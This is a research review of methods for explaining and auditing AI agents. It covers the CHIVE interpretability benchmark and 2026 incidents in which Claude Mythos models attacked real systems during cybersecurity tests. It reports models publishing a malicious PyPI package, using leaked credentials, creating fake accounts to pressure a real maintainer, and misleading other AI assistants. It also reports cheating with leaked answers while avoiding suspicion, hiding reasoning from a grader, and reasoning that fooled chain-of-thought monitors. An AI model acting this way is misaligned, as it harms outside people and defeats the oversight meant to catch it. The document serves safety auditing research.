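Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid implanting anything. They look for odd behaviour in existing models and establish its causes by experiment. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
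3. The investigator edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

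To score an interpretability tool, Karvonen and colleagues give a predictor model the conversation and a proposed edit, and ask how likely the edit is to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 points. They run the edit to get the reference answer, which is "yes" if the frequency changed by at least 50 points and "no" if it changed by at most 15. The test leaves out edits that fall in between. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The table shows AUROC for 1,294 such questions about Gemma.

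| Predictor's information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in sentences | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools did influence the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In a sample of 479 edits that had an effect, only three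 came with a description that stated the cause.

CHIVE also has many exclusion rules. Karvonen and colleagues began with 4,433 questions about Gemma and kept 29% of them. They dropped behaviours with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they could not reproduce. They wanted to avoid cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They also balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

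Unusually, they then put the excluded questions back. On all 4,433 questions, scores were a few points lower but the tools still gave no uplift, so these filters did not create the main result. The filters did make one method look slightly worse relative to its rival. Karvonen and colleagues had trained Qwen3.5-397B to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour. On the questions that passed the filters, it was about level with Opus, with an AUROC lead of 0.013 that could be chance. On the full set it led by 0.033, mostly because it did better on behaviours with vague causes.

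The larger set restores those questions, but the earlier choices still exclude behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses, edits with moderate effects, and investigations that the judge found unconvincing. The set also lacks conversations longer than 8,000 characters, which Karvonen and colleagues dropped to save money.

One suggested reason that tools do better on implanted behaviours is that narrow training fills a model's internal activity with content unrelated to the conversation. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent the word when nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

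This is plausible, but the two tests also involve different tasks. AuditBench's investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor knows the behaviour and has to judge a possible cause. A tool could help with the first task but not the second, even on the same model. The contrast is also smaller than it seems, because tools that use internal activity did not help on AuditBench's hardest models either.

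CHIVE also covers only questions that somebody could answer without any tool, by editing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and regard the test as a proxy. Developers turn to interpretability tools for questions they cannot answer by editing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but did not say so.

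## Using explanation methods to audit AI agents

Developers already face questions like this when an AI agent does something harmful. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said the models seemed to have believed these systems were part of a simulation, and based this on repeated statements in their chains of thought. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that a model's statements were not enough evidence for a strong claim about its beliefs.

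### Decisive and supporting evidence

The most serious of these incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. It had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

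Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The methods behind this conclusion contributed very different amounts.

| Method | Finding | Role in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | The basis of the withdrawn explanation |
| Rerunning the model from a chosen point with edited evidence | Clearer signs of a real internet barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Closest to decisive |
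| Showing fresh copies of the model each tool output by itself | They were much more likely to take the output for that of a real system | Strong support |
| Asking follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outsider would see them | Some support |
| Reading internal activity | Its statements may sometimes have differed from its internal state, or been more confident | Weak support, by Anthropic's own description |

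The conclusion would stand without the last row. The reruns also show that a single run can be misleading. In another incident, an internal research model immediately stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on with the attack. From the original run alone, the model would appear to be acting on its values.

Internal evidence matters more in some other cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, describes an agent that accidentally saw the answers to its task. It submitted a leaked answer but widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Features labelled as rationalising theft and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and a tool that puts internal activity into words described a plan to "cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".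 The agent's actions already showed that it had used the leaked answer, so the internal evidence served as supporting evidence about its motive.

IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left this out of its written reasoning. The internal evidence would be decisive in such a case, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the method used to read the model's activity. Such methods may fall short, since descriptions of internal activity rarely stated the cause of a behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has separate sections on opaque reasoning and secret keeping, two abilities that would make a chain of thought less useful to an auditor.

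### The attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately ran such tests with internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs.

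In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real harm.

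Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". An obvious explanation is that it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI:

1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely work from such summaries, because the full record is too long for the model to read.
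2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would be harmful and out of scope.

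After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers were that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was a fictional character. It is weaker evidence that the model knew it was attacking a real person, because a direct question about harm may prompt the model to consider facts that it would not consider during a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The results also depend on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and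 what they did.

A direct order changed Mythos 5's behavior more than evidence did. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that said DO NOT ATTACK, the attack rate fell from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 samples, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 30%). Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model attacked at all, but the drop also suggests that its actions depended more on explicit orders than on whether the maintainer was real.

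The researchers then looked at Mythos 5's arguments. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers use such files too, so the file is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer, so a lack of ability does not explain this. All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable, and the researchers call this "motivated reasoning". But they knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

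The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training to test this. They could not have understood the incident without the chains of thought and the answers, but they say it is unclear how to verify them, since both come from the model under investigation. AISI and Anthropic worked together and discussed their findings, so their two reports are not fully independent. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

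### Explaining why a model did not attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios that tempted them to attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
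| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. An auditor who looked only at behaviour would miss this difference. However, the evidence for it comes from the models' own reasoning, and the researchers describe the models' reasons as indicative because many transcripts contained several reasons or were hard to interpret.

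The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or better at recognising tests.

In the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's testing before release, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. But in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although some of the gap may come from Opus 4.8 running out of room to continue.

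### One agent run compared with a benchmark case

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and outputs on one task. The trajectories in these incidents differ from typical benchmark cases in almost every way that affects scoring.

| | Typical benchmark case | Trajectory from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 tokens for an e-SNLI pair, 774 for a film review | 10 to 34 hours of work in Anthropic's four incidents |
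| Decisions | One label or one token | Many, such as finding an email provider, opening an account and publishing a package |
| Errors | Often left out | Sound and unsound steps in the same record |
| Motives | One known cue or implanted behaviour | Finishing the task, with occasional concern about harm |
| Reference answer | Marked words, a planted hint or a known habit | None |

An agent's decisions also depend on one another. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent's errors compound over a sequence of steps. If a method explains each decision correctly 90% of the time, it would explain about ten of them incorrectly in a trajectory of 100, and one of those could be the decision to attack. A 90% rate is optimistic, since attribution graphs succeeded on only about a quarter of short prompts.

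Errors and mixed motives make this harder. For example, GPT-2's indirect object circuit matches nearly all of the model's correct answers but few of its mistakes. AISI found that models often said in one part of a run that the internet services were real and in another part that they were simulated. An explanation that quoted only one of these statements would be accurate about part of the run but misleading about the whole.

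The usual exclusion rules would have removed the UK trajectory on any of three grounds, because it is too long, the model's conclusion about the maintainer was wrong, and its reasoning is inconsistent. The standard hint test scores only changed answers, so it would also have dropped AISI's most informative result. The 16 additions did not stop Mythos 5, which showed the researchers that the model's stated reason was not the whole explanation.

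### Tests of explanations for agents

Three studies from 2026 score explanations of agents directly, and each has its own selection problem.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) describes a method that turns an agent's trajectory into a structured report and then into a short narrative. For each step, the report records what the task required, whether the agent acted as if it had met each requirement, and what evidence it had. The paper applies the method to 548 trajectories from agents that answered questions, mostly with tools such as web search.

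People checked the results against the original trajectory for only 32 of these. Of those, 21 had ten steps or fewer and only four had more than 30. On average, the reports matched 82% of a human annotator's entries, compared with 6% when a language model filled in the same form by itself. The reports did not get worse on the long trajectories, but four examples, all from one type of agent, are little evidence that this holds in general.

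Vineis and colleagues used a language model to judge the full set of narratives. The model was lenient. People had also rated a subset, and the model gave poor overall ratings to only 11 of the 33 narratives that they had rated poorly.

They also excluded cases where a method produced nothing after 20 attempts. This made the competing method, which asked a language model to summarise trajectories directly, look better. It failed on 99 of the 548 trajectories, partly because a trajectory and its instructions could exceed 250,000 tokens, the length of more than 300 film reviews. In the subset that people checked, 26 of its 32 summaries remained after the exclusions, and people rated 8 of those 26 (31%) as good overall. If the missing six count as failures, the figure is 25%.

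A narrative can match the trajectory and still give the wrong reason for the agent's actions. The system accepts an agent's own reflections as "internal evidence" and does not flag a step supported only by them. If "the target is part of the exercise" had been a requirement in the UK test, Mythos 5's repeated statements might have counted as support for it. Vineis and colleagues say that their method shows the agent's process and does not judge whether the agent was right.

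*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a simple agent that adjusts electricity generation to match demand. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each action. The researchers chose 20 actions that went in the wrong direction even though the agent's planner had ranked a better one higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19.

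But the prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which assumes there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues also did not record how they picked the 20 actions, and say they cannot rule out cherry-picking. Their confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%, but it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. If the agent had made 60 such mistakes in the period studied, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% (16 of 60) to 93% (56 of 60), depending on the results for the other 40.

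In a cleaner experiment, the researchers raised the agent's demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten steps. This shifted the agent's estimate of demand by up to 490 megawatts, but none of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. They accurately described the agent's estimate, which was wrong. The researchers tested only one size of increase, under 1% of the grid's capacity, and each explanation covered a single step, so the change may have been too small for anyone to notice.

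*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations by running the agent again. The agents are small networks that play a survival game. Suppose the explanation is that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. A language model turns this into a prediction, for example that the agent will do something else if there is no iron nearby. The researchers then edit the game and compare the prediction with what the agent actually does, so a plausible but false explanation should fail.

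Over 41 scenarios, Kim, Mun and colleagues found that 46% of the predictions drawn from their method's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. An ordinary language model's explanations scored 99% for fluency and 14% for faithfulness. But each method is tested on different predictions, because the predictions come from its own explanations. An explanation that mentions one simple habit leads to easier predictions than one that describes a long plan. The researchers therefore also measure how informative the explanations are. Theirs scored 0.90, level with the best alternative, so vagueness probably does not explain their method's higher accuracy.

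This approach is close to what AISI did with Mythos 5, but a game is much easier to rerun. Its whole state fits in a file, and the agent cannot tell that anyone has edited it.

### Testing on tasks close to real use

Some interpretability researchers think the field should worry less about whether an explanation is complete and more about whether it helps with a real problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case and recommend choosing tasks that resemble an important safety problem, measuring whether a method helps with them, and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

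One example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition and checked whether the model still behaved well. The result was useful even without a full account of the model's reasoning.

The incidents of 2026 mostly support this view. The simple method of rerunning a model with edited evidence overturned an explanation that had seemed natural to experts. In AuditBench, too, the most useful tools needed no access to the model's internals. A practical task also avoids much of the problem with reference answers, because a tester can score whether an auditor found the harmful action or predicted the next one.

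Someone still has to choose the tasks. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, and it did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release checks. It has since added one. A task modelled on the last incident may not help predict the next one, and a task that looks realistic is less so if the model recognises it as a test.

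### When combining methods helps

Auditors can also reply that no single method has to be reliable, because they use several. Combining methods works best when they fail on different cases. Suppose three methods each miss 30% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of harmful runs will be missed by all three.

Now suppose that in 20% of harmful runs, the agent's misleading written reasoning causes all three methods to miss the harm, and that each method independently misses 12.5% of the other runs. Each method still misses 30% overall, but using all three together still misses about 20%. An auditor who knew only the individual miss rates could not tell these two situations apart.

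Something like the second situation arose with Mythos 5. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The same reasoning had persuaded the company's investigators in July, so having another person or model read the same text would have added little.

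Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an agent's actions, reliably detected this kind of behaviour, and its cyberattack filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Fresh copies of the model that saw only individual tool outputs were also less inclined to believe the environment was simulated, since they had not read the earlier reasoning. Combining methods is therefore most useful when some of them do not depend on the agent's own explanation of its behaviour.

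Using several methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three methods wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs and their errors are independent, about 14% of harmless runs get at least one flag. Requiring all three to agree would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the auditor would then miss any harmful run that even one method missed. Disagreements can also be useful. AISI learned most from comparing Mythos 5's statements about an attack with whether it went ahead.

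The reliance on simulation is a harder problem to fix. AISI's reruns, follow-up questions and 100 scenarios all used invented environments. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the reruns and questions because it was too aware of the simulation, and in the 100 scenarios it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment, but its reasoning in the reruns showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. More scenarios of the same kind would not show whether it would also refrain from attacking when it did not suspect a test.
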